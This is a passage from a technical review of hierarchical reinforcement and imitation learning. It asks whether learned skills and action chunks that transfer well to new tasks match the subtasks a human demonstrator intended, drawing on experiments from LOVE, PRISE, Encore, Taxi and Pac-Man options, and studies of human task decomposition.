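On the three-object tasks, a skill library with most of its cuts in the wrong place did about as well as one with nearly all of them in the right place. Exposure to the recordings doesn't fully explain the gain, because a learner that first trained to copy them, without any skills, improved noticeably only on the three-object task with a reward for each object, and by less than the learners with LOVE or DDO skills.

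Jiang and colleagues found that no single DDO skill went to an object and picked it up, but the skills consistently moved towards objects before stopping at seemingly random places. A learner that calls such a skill ends up near an object and can then pick it up with another skill or a few primitive actions. The researchers think this helped exploration, which fits the account in the previous section.

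The VTA library with a minimum length had almost the same boundary precision and recall as the DDO library, but its skills showed no apparent structure and brought no gain over learning without skills. On three objects, two libraries with very different boundary scores transferred equally well. DDO probably transferred better than VTA because its skills headed for objects, which boundary F1 doesn't measure.

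DDO's arbitrary stopping points do more harm on longer lists because the disadvantage on each errand multiplies. Suppose that a learner exploring at random is three times less likely to complete one errand with the DDO skills than with the LOVE skills. It is then 27 times less likely to complete three in a row and 243 times less likely to complete five. If the reward comes only at the end, a learner can overcome the 27-fold disadvantage with more practice and still fail to overcome the 243-fold one. The time limit may also matter, because every attempt ends after 50 steps. The shortest routes take about 16 steps for three objects and about 26 for five, so longer lists leave less room for detours.

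### What the hardest setting supports

The last row of the table gives some support to the view that transfer reveals the intended subtasks. When the task was hard enough, the only library that matched the reference was also the only one with which the agent learned anything. A three-dimensional version of the game gave similar evidence. The agent sees panoramic images and must collect four coloured blocks in order, with a reward only at the end, using skills learned from recordings in which two blocks are collected. LOVE's skills each went to a block and picked it up, and the agent quickly reached the best possible score. DDO's skills also headed for the blocks and lasted only a few steps, and the agent made some progress but needed far more practice. All the other methods failed.

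These results are evidence that match and transfer are linked, and inferring a match from success in these settings would have been correct for these libraries. But a five-object list consists of the same errands as a three-object list, so skills that fetch objects fit the new tasks because of how the designer built those tasks, whatever the demonstrator had in mind. The comparison also lacked a sensible alternative, such as a library that separates walking to an object from picking it up. That library would need two choices per errand instead of one, but it might also have solved the hardest setting. If so, success there would not have shown which of the two divisions was intended.

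There is also the question of why LOVE's cuts matched the reference. Jiang and colleagues chose to shorten the description because they wanted skills that speed up new tasks. They reasoned that compressing data requires finding structure that recurs across recordings, and that a new task can reuse recurring structure. LOVE counts the cost of naming the skills in a recording:

cost = (average number of skills per recording) × (entropy of skill use)

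If ten fetch skills are equally common, naming three of them takes 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 bits, while naming 16 single steps could take up to 37 bits. A library with one skill for each ordered list of three different objects would have 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 skills, so naming the right one would take log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits. By this measure alone, the whole-list skills would be slightly better than the fetch skills.

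In practice, LOVE has a fixed number of skills, and 2,000 recordings are probably too few to learn 720 separate ones. LOVE's objective also omits the length of the skills' own description, which Jiang and colleagues leave for future work. The match between LOVE's skills and the errands thus depends both on limits the researchers set and on errands recurring in the recordings. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method might pick up noisy or unhelpful behaviour from less tidy data. If a demonstrator's habits recur as often as the demonstrator's subtasks, the objective does not favour the subtasks.

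### Action chunks

LOVE at least searches the recordings for structure, but many robot systems work well with multi-step pieces that nobody claims are subtasks. For example, SPiRL's skills came from windows placed at random in the recordings. Q-chunking used a simpler piece, the action chunk, which is a fixed-length run of actions.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly every large project to train robot policies since ACT, a 2023 chunking method, has used action chunks. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise describes them as the standard interface for many robot policies, from small ones that copy a single task to large models that take instructions in words.

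The end of a chunk does not show where a subtask ends. *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) explains that most policies predict H actions, carry out only the first h, then discard the rest and predict again. Engineers choose both H and h. The end of one chunk may not line up with the start of the next, so the robot's movement can jump at the boundary, which work on smooth chunks tries to fix.

Lazzati and colleagues asked why action chunks help. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. They took a policy trained to predict 20 actions at a time and ran it in two ways. In the first, the robot carried out several of the predicted actions in order. In the second, it took one action at each step, chosen from what the camera had shown some steps earlier. This delayed policy has no multi-step actions, and so nothing that could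 count as a subtask, yet it matched or beat the chunked policy on average across the 90 tasks.

A delay works partly because people don't react instantly. Lazzati and colleagues could predict a demonstrator's action better from the scene ten steps earlier than from the current scene. A chunk captures this lag by accident, since most of its actions are based on an old observation. In other tasks, a delay didn't fully explain the benefit of chunking. There, they matched chunking by choosing the delay at random, which makes one policy behave like an average of many.

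Action chunks can also help by limiting how errors build up. A policy trained to copy demonstrations makes small errors, which lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger ones. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunks can prevent these errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without constant correction. The result holds even if the demonstrator chooses every action from the current state alone, without following a longer plan.

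These results show that a benefit people often credit to acting in longer units can come from reaction time and error control. But they concern imitation, and Lazzati and colleagues tested their policies on tasks that the demonstrations already covered, so the results don't measure how fast a learner picks up a new task. The Q-chunking results in the previous section are closer to a transfer test.

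If fixed-length chunks only roughly approximate the natural parts of a task, chunks of varying length should work better. In *Adaptive Action Chunking via Multi-Chunk Q Value Estimation*, Shin, Chae and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose the length of each chunk based on its current state, and it consistently beat agents with fixed lengths on 34 difficult tasks. But varying lengths should also help if some moments call for quick reactions and others don't. The agent picks a length by estimating the reward to expect from each candidate, so its chunks may or may not match the demonstrator's plan.

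### Skills built like text tokens

Language models process text in common fragments rather than letter by letter. A program first builds a vocabulary of these fragments using byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one new symbol. The fragments are useful, but many are not words. Researchers have applied the same procedure to recorded actions.

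Suppose that in the 14 steps from the first section, the agent moves right three times and up twice and picks up the key, then moves down twice and left once and picks up the cup, then moves left three times and picks up the flower. The program chooses which pair to merge by frequency alone. It merges "left, pick up" first because that pair occurs twice and no other pair occurs more than once without overlapping itself. The resulting skill starts partway through an errand. With different boards, the first merge might instead be "pick up, left", which joins the end of one errand to the start of the next.

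*PRISE* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this to robot arms. It first sorted continuous movements into ten codes based partly on the state, so the same code can produce different movements in different situations. It then merged frequent sequences of codes, ignoring the state, into a vocabulary of 200 skills of varying length.

The methods learned their skills from two collections of recordings. In MetaWorld, scripted programs performed 45 tasks, 100 times each. In LIBERO, people steering a robot performed 90 tasks, 50 times each. The transfer test gave each method five demonstrations of a new task and measured how often it then succeeded. The table shows average success rates over five new MetaWorld tasks and eight new LIBERO tasks, with four runs of each method.

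| Method | MetaWorld | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Copies single actions, no pretraining | 17.3% | 40.4% |
| Copies single actions, pretrained vision | 57.9% | 39.0% |
| Fixed-length chunks (ACT), pretrained vision | 59.3% | 42.0% |
| Ten action codes, no merging | 60.1% | 43.5% |
| Ten action codes, with merging (PRISE) | 66.8% | 52.7% |

Compared with the row without merging, the longer skills added about 7 percentage points in MetaWorld and 9 in LIBERO. Most of the gain over learning from scratch in MetaWorld came from the pretrained part of the network that processes images. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best of ten checkpoints for each run. Despite the overall gain, merging lowered success from 45% to 28% on a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates.

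When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of codes from 10 to 40 or 50, frequent sequences became rarer, the skills became shorter, and the advantage of merging shrank, as expected if the benefit came from skills that last longer and recur often. Some of the skills may still match actions a person would name, such as lowering the arm to the table, the researchers' example of what they hoped to find, but the success rates don't show how many do.

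Yunis, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Subwords as Skills*, went further and ignored the state altogether. Their program groups similar actions, merges frequent sequences, and keeps 16 skills of up to ten steps each. Each skill replays its sequence whatever happens. They tested the skills with reinforcement learning agents on tasks with rare rewards, including a four-legged robot crossing a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen. In the mazes and the kitchen, agents with these skills did well, although results varied a lot across the five runs, while most rival methods scored zero. Extracting the skills took about three seconds, against about 36 hours for skills of the SPiRL type without a prior.

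The comparison has weaknesses. Yunis and colleagues lacked the resources to tune one of the rival methods, and SPiRL with its prior was very strong in the kitchen, where the recordings closely resembled the new task. The maze results are still informative because the robot in those recordings wandered between random points, often crashing into walls or flipping over. The researchers filtered out stretches in which it barely moved. Skills taken from one maze worked in a different maze even when the program used only 1% of the recordings, or about ten.

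Any subtasks the demonstrator had in that maze were presumably like "reach the next corner". The program never sees the robot's position, so it can't learn such a skill. Its 16 skills moved the robot roughly straight or turned it, yet agents using them explored far more of the maze in the first million steps than the comparison agents did. "Turn left" may also be a subtask, at a finer level, but the faster exploration doesn't show which level the demonstrator had in mind, and a skill library can do well while missing the coarser level entirely.

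Yunis and colleagues also tried recordings in which the demonstrator acted at random, and so had no subtasks. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that receives a reward at every step, skills from random recordings were nearly as good as skills from an expert's. This result is weaker than it looks, because the skills from random recordings were probably very short. In a related test on Hopper, every version of the method also did worse than ordinary learning without skills, so the skills may not have helped at all.

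By 2026, chunks with no intended meaning were standard in robot learning, and researchers were still studying how best to choose their length. The more general question of what makes a good division of behaviour was also open. Klissarov and colleagues write in their overview that "it is still not clear what constitutes good structure".

### When a detail of movement transfers

The cases so far have transferred a library of skills, whether the skills were divided well or badly. A demonstration can also help with a new task through a detail of how the demonstrator moved, without any division into subtasks. *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. Its system gives recorded demonstrations to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent studies the recordings, writes a program to control a robot arm, tries it in up to 15 starting situations,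 and revises it. The researchers then freeze the program and test it on 50 new situations. The agent never sees the official success signal.

For each task, researchers ran one agent with three demonstrations and another with none. In 30 of the tasks, the instruction asked for something the demonstrations did not show. For example, one task asked the robot to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, while the relevant demonstrations showed someone opening the middle drawer. The program written with demonstrations succeeded in all 50 attempts, and the one written without them never succeeded.

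The agent without demonstrations understood the task and worked out which drawer to open. It could find, grip and pull a handle, since it opened the middle and top drawers. But the bottom handle was too close to the table for the gripper to pinch, and 33 versions of the agent's program failed to move the bottom drawer. The agent concluded that the robot could not open it.

In the demonstrations, the person had tilted the robot's wrist 15 to 36 degrees below horizontal and pushed down while pulling out. The other agent copied this. Its program tilted the open gripper by 20 degrees, rested the fingertips on top of the bar, and dragged. Both agents divided the task in much the same way, into reaching the handle and pulling the drawer open, but only this one used the tilt and the downward push.

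A separate experiment supports the same explanation. On a similar drawer task, an agent with the full recordings succeeded 50 times out of 50, while an agent that received only still images from the same recordings never succeeded. The images showed the stages of the task, but not how hard the person drove the arm downwards.

There are reasons not to make too much of this one drawer:

- Across all 60 altered tasks, the programs written with three demonstrations succeeded 96.3% of the time and those written without them 94.9%. With a single demonstration the rate was 93.0%, and the drawer program failed every time.
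- Demonstrations can also mislead or simply not help. In a task that asked for a plate on top of a cabinet, the agent with demonstrations gave up after 11 versions and scored 0 out of 50, while the agent without them kept searching and scored 50.
- Each figure for a task rests on one agent's program, so chance plays a large part. The drawer result did appear in two separate rounds, but an earlier overall advantage of 252 successes disappeared when the researchers removed a notes file that the agents had shared.

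Unlike the systems in the transfer tests above, Encore has no skill library, and its tasks share no code. A program also picks out the moments in each recording when the gripper opened or closed and the sharpest changes of direction, so the agent receives a task with several stages already divided. This makes it harder to rule out that subtasks played a part in the other tasks, though for the drawer both agents had the division and only one had the movement.

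On another set of tasks, the same system's gains from demonstrations do reveal something about the demonstrator's goals. The instructions were vague, such as to build a tower from blocks and boards, but the scoring required one particular structure. Agents without demonstrations could handle the blocks but didn't know what to build, and they never succeeded. With three demonstrations, the tower program succeeded 36 times out of 50, because the agent could see the finished structure in the images. A table of success rates would show a large gain from demonstrations for both the drawer and the tower, but only the programs and the agents' notes show that the drawer gain came from a movement and the tower gain from a goal.

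Copying details can also hurt performance. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the agent with full recordings reproduced the demonstrator's pauses between turns. Its program ran out of time and succeeded in 5 of 50 attempts, compared with 21 for the agent that had only the images.

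## Intended subtasks that transfer poorly

Skills can also match the demonstrator's subtasks and still do badly on a transfer test. This is hard to show because researchers first need to know what the subtasks were, which recordings alone don't reveal. Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz dealt with this problem in *Learning Options through Human Interaction* (2011) by asking people to name useful subtasks before demonstrating anything.

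### Buttons for Taxi and Pac-Man

The researchers recruited ten volunteers and assigned each to one of two games. In Taxi, the player drives around a 5 by 5 grid with obstacles, picks up a passenger and drops them off at a set destination. In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots while avoiding two ghosts. Two power pellets each let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time.

The volunteers first practised with buttons for single moves. The researchers then asked them for new buttons that would make winning "easier and faster", up to three for Taxi and four for Pac-Man.

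| Game | Proposed button | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Go to passenger and pick up | 60% |
| Taxi | Go to destination and drop off | 60% |
| Taxi | Go to passenger | 40% |
| Taxi | Go to destination | 40% |
| Taxi | Pick up or drop off | 40% |
| Taxi | Move away from obstacles | 20% |
| Pac-Man | Go to the closest food | 100% |
| Pac-Man | Avoid ghost | 100% |
| Pac-Man | Go to the nearest power pellet | 100% |
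| Pac-Man | Eat the ghost | 40% |

All the percentages are multiples of 20, so each game probably had five players. The Taxi players disagreed about whether going somewhere and picking something up is one subtask or two, which is also how the rival decompositions in the grid example differ. A button that would make a game easier may also differ from the plan a player follows with the ordinary buttons. Still, these answers come much closer to the players' own subtasks than a division an annotator writes down afterwards.

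Six of the volunteers then taught the buttons to an agent. The researchers picked the buttons that most of the other participants had proposed. These were two for Taxi (driving combined with a pick-up or a drop-off) and three for Pac-Man (all except "eat the ghost"). Every Pac-Man player had proposed all three, so the Pac-Man teachers taught subtasks they had named themselves. But a Taxi teacher who thought of driving and picking up as separate steps may have had to teach a button that combined them.

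For each button, the teacher answered yes-or-no questions about which features of the game the button depended on, such as the passenger's location, and then showed the agent what to do from random starting positions, one primitive action at a time. A program learned the start set, policy and stopping rule from these examples. Its accuracy became acceptable after about 40 examples, and teaching took an average of no more than 15 minutes in Taxi and 20 in Pac-Man.

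### Faster planning, lower reward

Subramanian and colleagues compared these human options with primitive actions and with options from an automatic method. This method looks for bottlenecks, the states an agent passes through most often when solving a set of related tasks, and builds an option for reaching each one. In Taxi it produced nine options, one each for four pick-up points, four destinations and the centre of the grid.

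They measured how long a planning algorithm took to find a policy with each set of actions, and how much reward that policy earned. The algorithm already has a model of the game, so the times measure computation rather than practice playing the game.

| Game | Actions | Computation time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Primitive actions | 17.45 s | −2.294 |
| Taxi | Human options | 10.45 s | −4.294 |
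| Taxi | Automatic options | 25.75 s | −4.311 |
| Pac-Man | Primitive actions | 600 s | 1,890 |
| Pac-Man | Human options | 60.45 s | 1,790 |
| Pac-Man | Automatic options | 120.47 s | 1,442 |

Planning was fastest with human options in both games. In Pac-Man, it took a tenth as long as with primitive actions and half as long as with automatic options. The researchers write that automatic options were also faster than primitive actions, but that holds only for Pac-Man. In a separate test on Taxi, an agent learning by trial and error learned faster with human options than with automatic ones.

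Final reward gives a different ranking. Human options earned less than primitive actions in both games, by about 5% in Pac-Man. They did much better than automatic options in Pac-Man and about the same in Taxi. The human subtasks would therefore seem helpful if judged by speed, but harmful if judged by final reward against primitive actions. The agent also played the same games for which the volunteers had proposed the buttons, which should have favoured their subtasks more than a new task would.

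The two Taxi buttons divide the task perfectly, so the division itself can't have caused the loss in reward. The quickest trip consists of the shortest route to the passenger, a pick-up, the shortest route to the destination and a drop-off. An agent that pressed the two buttons in order would make exactly this trip, provided each button moved the taxi along the shortest route.

Subramanian and colleagues blame the loss on the planning algorithm's approximate model of each option. Errors in the learned options may have added to it, since people's demonstrations were imperfect and the program copied them imperfectly. But the automatic options, which divided a trip into the same two parts without using demonstrations, earned almost the same reward, so imperfect demonstrations were probably not the main cause.

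Options based on human behaviour don't always lower the final reward. In *Human-like Action Segmentation for Option Learning*, from the same year, Shim and Thomaz recorded 18 people performing simple actions with coloured objects for 20 minutes each, in any order they liked. Their program cut the recordings wherever one action seldom followed another, a rule based on how people find boundaries in behaviour they watch. It found 36 options, such as uncovering a button and then pushing it.

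With these options, a simulated agent approached the best policy about three times as fast as with primitive actions, and faster than an agent with bottleneck options. It still reached the best policy in the end. The participants never stated any subtasks, so the result shows that dividing a task at human-like boundaries can help, but not that following a person's own plan does. The researchers found all the boundaries they expected in the pooled recordings, but not in one person's recordings alone.

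### What the Pac-Man buttons missed

In Pac-Man, the stated subtasks had gaps. None of the three buttons was for eating a ghost after a power pellet, so the options didn't cover the parts of the game where this was possible. An agent limited to such options can't always learn the best policy. The gap was partly due to the researchers' selection rule, which dropped "eat the ghost" as a minority choice. But three of the five players hadn't proposed it, though they had room for a fourth button.

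Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the reward function did not reflect the players' priorities, because "points matter less than survival" to a person playing Pac-Man. If so, a library would lose points by matching the players' subtasks exactly. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and players may simply not have thought of eating ghosts as a separate move. Scoring the agents by how long they survived would help settle the question.

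The options also rarely ran to completion. Suppose the closest food is six steps away and a ghost enters the corridor after two. An agent that must finish "go to the closest food" takes four more steps towards the ghost and may lose a life, while an agent with primitive actions can turn back at once. "Avoid ghost" has the opposite problem because it has no natural end.

The players surely didn't want Pac-Man to walk into a ghost. They probably meant something like "go to the closest food unless a ghost comes near", but the name of the button left out the exception. The teaching procedure could have left it out too, because if a teacher answered that the food button did not depend on the ghosts, the program ignored them when it learned that button. In that case the player's subtask is sensible, and the fault lies in how the researchers turned it into an option.

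One remedy is to let the agent drop an option as soon as another action looks better. Subramanian and colleagues note that existing methods for deciding when to interrupt an option rely on particular features of the task, so it is unclear which works best in general. They propose treating the subtasks as modules that all run at once and compete for control. This may describe a Pac-Man player better than a sequence of options does. However, boundary F1 would then be hard to apply, because a player who seeks food and avoids ghosts at the same time has no clear point where one subtask ends and the next begins.

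A skill can be too rigid even in ordinary situations. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses a ready-made door-opening skill on a stuck door. The door needs an unusual push and jiggle, which the fixed skill can't produce but a robot free to choose its own movements might discover. "Open the door" is still the right subtask, but the learned skill works on fewer doors than the person who named it had in mind.

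### Correct subgoals that slow exploration

A sensible subtask can slow learning even when its policy is perfect. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) showed this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent started in the upper left room and received a reward only for reaching a goal in the lower right one. The experiment used no demonstrations, but a person would probably name the doorways as subgoals, and the agent must pass through some of them to reach the goal.

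The researchers wrote an option for reaching each of the four doorways and gave these options to agents that also kept their primitive actions.

| Doorway options available | Learning compared with no options |
|---|---|
| From the start, in every room | Much slower |
| After 20 attempts, in every room | Same at first, then rapid improvement |
| From the start, but not in the goal room | Faster |

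Before the agent has found the reward, it explores more or less at random. The goal is at least five steps from any doorway. From a doorway five steps away, an agent that picks among four moves at random has a (1/4)^5 chance, or about 1 in 1,000, of taking one particular shortest route if each move works as planned. With the doorway options, it has seven choices at the doorway and eight after that, so the chance drops to about 1 in 29,000. Mistakes also set the agent back further, because a wrong option takes it all the way back to a doorway instead of one step off course.

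Once the agent has reached the goal a few times, it has learned that squares near the goal are valuable and stops choosing options that lead away from them. This is why the same options helped when the agent received them after 20 attempts.

Jong and colleagues then changed how the agents explored. They set every initial estimate of future reward very high, so that an agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions until it learns they are worth less. The options no longer did harm, but they no longer helped either, even when the researchers added an option that went straight to the goal from anywhere. The agent still had to try all the alternatives before it could be sure this option was best.

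The effect of replacing primitive actions with options depended on where they were replaced. An agent that used only options until it reached the goal room, and only primitive actions inside it, learned very quickly because it had to learn about far fewer squares. An agent that used only doorway options everywhere could behave optimally only if the goal was in a doorway.

The four options were therefore harmful, useful or irrelevant depending on when the agent received them, where it could use them and how it explored, even though they matched the doorways equally well in every case. A researcher who ran only the first test in the table might have concluded that doorways were the wrong subgoals.

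In one experiment, an agent received doorway options after 20 attempts, with policies learned by replaying its stored experience, and improved markedly. Another agent replayed the same experience without creating any options and improved just as much, so the replay rather than the division into subtasks could explain the whole gain.

### Right subtask, unreliable policy

The Taxi example suggests that a good division can lose reward because of how the agent carries it out. This problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose a demonstrator thinks of loading a dishwasher as five subtasks, and the robot's learned policy for each one succeeds 80% of the time. If success on one subtask doesn't affect the next, the robot completes all five with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. Now suppose a program divides the same recordings into five pieces that nobody had in mind, but the robot can perform each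 one 95% of the time. The robot then completes all five with probability 0.95^5, or 77%.

| Division | Success per piece | All five, one try each | All five, two tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended subtasks | 80% | 33% | 82% |
| Unintended pieces | 95% | 77% | 99% |

With one try per piece, the robot completes the task more than twice as often using the unintended pieces. The program could even cut the task into 21 pieces at 95% each and still succeed slightly more often than with the five intended subtasks at 80% each. But the difference comes from how reliably the robot executes each piece. It would shrink if the researchers improved the policies for the intended subtasks or allowed a second try, which raises an 80% success rate to 96%. The test score therefore depends on choices unrelated to the demonstrator.

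The example assumes that the subtasks don't affect one another, which is often false. A robot that finishes one subtask in an awkward position may be much less likely to complete the next. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a possible case in a system where an agent calls a learned policy for parts of a task and can also move the arm itself. When the agent called the policy again after moving the arm or gripper, the gripper was an average of 80.1 mm from the movements in the training recordings. In the researchers' own system, the gripper was 25.5 mm away when the agent first called the policy.

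Attempts that included one of these later calls succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the system's other attempts. The distance may not fully explain the difference. The agent made these later calls only when the policy had left the task unfinished the first time, so the tasks may also have been harder.

### Subtasks that don't suit the robot

People also tend to name subtasks that suit a human body and human knowledge. A shop worker might describe restocking milk as "take a carton and put it on the shelf". In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to do this in a realistic shop. The robot could grasp a carton in its box only from the top, but it couldn't place the carton on an upper shelf with that grip, so it had to put the carton on a table and grasp it again from the side. The researchers list ten steps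 for the whole job. A person could probably shift the carton in their hand without thinking of it as a step.

In one study, 16 people taught a robot by guiding its arm, both in one continuous demonstration and in segments they chose themselves. The robot did better with the segments for ten people and with the continuous demonstration for five, and the two tied for one person. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 30% of the time, so the study is only weak evidence that people's own segments help.

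Whether a subtask suits an agent depends on what the agent knows as well as on its body shape. Many recent systems use a planner, often a language model that can process images, to name the next subtask, and a low-level policy to turn it into movements. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which describes such a system for open-world video games, notes that freely worded subtasks can be too abstract for the policy to carry out reliably, or so narrow that the planner has to make decisions too often. The system therefore restricts the planner to a fixed set of subtasks, each with starting conditions, visible signs of success and failure, and a time limit. Most players would treat "collect ten logs" as one subtask, but this system would divide it into a series of short collecting tasks.

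In *RDD*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether subtasks should be chosen to suit the low-level policy. Their Retrieval-Based Demonstration Decomposer (RDD) cuts a recording into pieces that look like those the policy trained on. The researchers kept the policy fixed and trained the planner on three recordings of each task, changing only how they cut the recordings. The table gives the average success rate on 13 simulated robot tasks.

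| How the researchers cut the planner's recordings | Success |
|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 52.6% |
| Ten equal pieces | 71.3% |
| Where the camera image changed most clearly | 71.4% |
| Where a language model judged that one step ended | 72.6% |
| To resemble the policy's training pieces (RDD) | 74.9% |
| By the rule that had cut the policy's training data | 75.1% |

That last rule made a cut whenever the gripper opened or closed, the arm paused, or the recording ended. It performed best, as Yan and colleagues expected, because it gave the planner the subtasks the policy had already learned. They acknowledge that their method favours commands the policy can execute over possibly better ones that it can't.

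The differences between the methods are small, though. Results varied by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points between runs, and even splitting into ten equal pieces came within 4 points of the best rule. Only the gap between training the planner and not training it is large. The comparison also included no human labels. The closest substitute was the language model, which had to find the moments when the robot finished one step and began the next. It did slightly worse than RDD, which fits the idea that a natural division can suit a policy less well, but the gap is well within the variation between runs.

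Other work has tested subtask descriptions more directly, with mixed results. In *FineVLA* (2026), robot policies trained on detailed instructions did better than policies trained on overall goals in all three simulated set-ups, by 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points. In *SuperSuit* (2026), adding verified subtask labels led to 0, 1 and 2 more successes out of 20 on three tasks, and the researchers do not consider the benefit established. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) compared several kinds of detailed description and found that the best kind varied by task.

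The right level of detail also depends on the learner. *StructRL* (2026) rewarded a robot for completing subtasks while it practised household tasks. For putting leftovers away, a moderate version gave separate rewards for getting the chicken into the bowl, the vegetable into the bowl and the bowl into the fridge. Finer versions added checkpoints for individual movements. The robot performed best with a moderate number of subtasks, and its performance fell when the division became too fine.

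*Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) found that agents trained on broad instructions could follow detailed ones, while agents trained on detailed instructions failed on broad ones. An agent trained on detailed instructions could therefore fail even when a demonstrator who thinks in broad subtasks describes them accurately.

Even when the division of a task into stages is held fixed, the way an agent receives stage information can change its score. Ji (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Stage-Information Interfaces for VLA Fine-Tuning*, used a language model to divide recordings of ten robot tasks into stages. For a task with a stove and a moka pot, the stages were pressing the stove's button, placing the pot and retracting the arms. One version of the policy received only the instruction for the whole task. Another also received the name of the current stage, and a third received the stage's number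 instead of its name. Ji trained each version either directly or after a first round of training on the full instructions.

| Information given to the policy | Direct training | After a first round |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 57.5% | 49.1% |
| Whole task and stage name | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Whole task and stage number | 54.4% | 53.8% |

With direct training, both kinds of stage information lowered the average success rate, and the names lowered it more. Ji suggests that using a separate phrase for each stage gives the policy fewer examples of each phrase. After a first round, the stage numbers did best in all three runs. The results are noisy, and in one of the three direct runs the policy with stage names beat the one with only the full instruction by more than 8 points. But the names and numbers marked the same stages, so any difference between them comes from how the policy used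 the information, and a low score with the stage names would be weak evidence that the stages were wrong.

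## Whether people divide tasks in the way that best helps new learning

A defender of the inference can argue that intended subtasks rarely transfer badly. People have limited time and memory, so they should settle on subtasks that make their later tasks easier. If they do, a program that looks for useful skills will tend to divide a task the same way a person does, and good transfer will be a sign of a match. Psychologists have tested whether people divide tasks efficiently and have found a fair amount of support, mostly on small maps.

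### What makes one division the best

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) formalized the idea in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*. They treat the world as a map of places joined by reversible moves, and the tasks as all the shortest trips from one place to another. A candidate hierarchy divides the map into connected regions and gives the agent one option for each way out of a region. The agent can still make single moves, and it uses the same options on every task.

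To score a hierarchy, imagine filling in the agent's choices at random, both what it does at each place on each task and what it does at each place while an option runs. The score, called the model evidence, is the probability that these random choices reproduce all the correct solutions:

evidence = 1 / (k₁ × k₂ × … × k_m)

Here k_i is the number of alternatives available at step i of the solutions. If an earlier task has already settled the choice, k_i is 1 and the step requires no search.

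Suppose an agent is in a room with two doorways, five steps from one of them, and can choose among four moves at every place. Without options, the agent has to learn five choices among four moves for each task that leads out through that doorway, which gives 4^5 = 1,024 possible sequences. With an option for each doorway, the agent has to learn one choice among six (four moves and two options) on the first such task, as well as the five moves inside the option. On every later task from the same place, it only has to learn the choice among six.

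| Tasks that use the route | Combinations without options | Combinations with doorway options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 6,144 |
| 2 | 1 million | 36,864 |
| 3 | 1.1 billion | 221,184 |

The option hurts the score if only one task uses it and helps from the second task on. The score counts a skill's own moves against it once, and every extra option adds to the agent's choices, so one enormous skill for each task doesn't score best. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama's difficulty measures lack this limit.

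The evidence also determines how long an agent has to search and how briefly someone could write the solutions down. If random choices give a particular solution with probability p, an agent guessing at random needs 1/p attempts on average to find it, and the shortest code for it takes log₂(1/p) bits. For n solutions, the evidence is the product of their probabilities, which gives:

geometric mean of attempts = (1 / evidence)^(1/n)

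total code length = log₂(1 / evidence)

Higher evidence therefore means a shorter search and a shorter description. In the two-task example, the code takes 20 bits without options and about 15 with them. Solway and colleagues' proof covers the search for both the subtasks and the tasks.

They illustrated this with a simulated grid of four rooms. An agent with options for reaching the doorways found the shortest route to a goal much sooner than an agent limited to single moves. A third agent, with options for walking into the corners, learned much more slowly than the agent without options. Its options added choices but seldom led anywhere useful. Across four candidate divisions of the grid, the mean search ranged from 685 to 65,947 attempts, and the division that followed the rooms had the highest evidence.

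The result is compatible with Jong and colleagues' finding that doorway options slowed learning when an agent had them from the start. The best hierarchy is best only on average over a set of tasks, so it can still be poor for a particular goal or for an agent that explores in a particular way.

### Towns, bus stops and a puzzle

Solway and colleagues then ran four experiments to see whether people find the division with the highest evidence. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten places by practising which three places lay next to each one, without ever seeing the whole map. Before making any paid deliveries, they chose where to put a bus stop that they could reach in one step from anywhere. The town had two halves joined by a single link, and the two places at the ends of that link were the best sites. After an adjustment for chance, people picked these two as their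 first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

*Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) appears to describe the same experiment and adds that only 23 of the 40 participants could draw the town accurately afterwards. Of those 23, 18 (78%) had put the bus stop at the bottleneck, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In an earlier version, the bottleneck had more neighbours than most places and came up more often on people's routes. Either could have explained the choice, so the researchers redesigned the town to rule out both.

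A bus stop is a shortcut, though, and a person might put it in the middle of town without ever treating the middle as a step in a plan. When *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* asked a similar question about teleportation, the answers agreed only moderately with the subgoals people named. The other three experiments avoid this problem:

- Ten people made deliveries in a town of 19 places with one place linking its two halves. On some trials they had to click on the places along the shortest route in any order, or on any one of them. They tended strongly to click on the linking place first. They had seen the whole map from time to time, so the experiment shows how they used the bottleneck and not that they discovered it.
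- Another 21 people, in the same town, saw a start, a goal and a third place, and said whether their route would take them through the third place. They answered correctly 98% of the time, and faster when the third place was the linking place than when it was one of its neighbours.
- In the last experiment, 35 people practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs of different ranks move between three posts and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. The best division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen people took the single-boundary solution more often, and seven took the other one more often.

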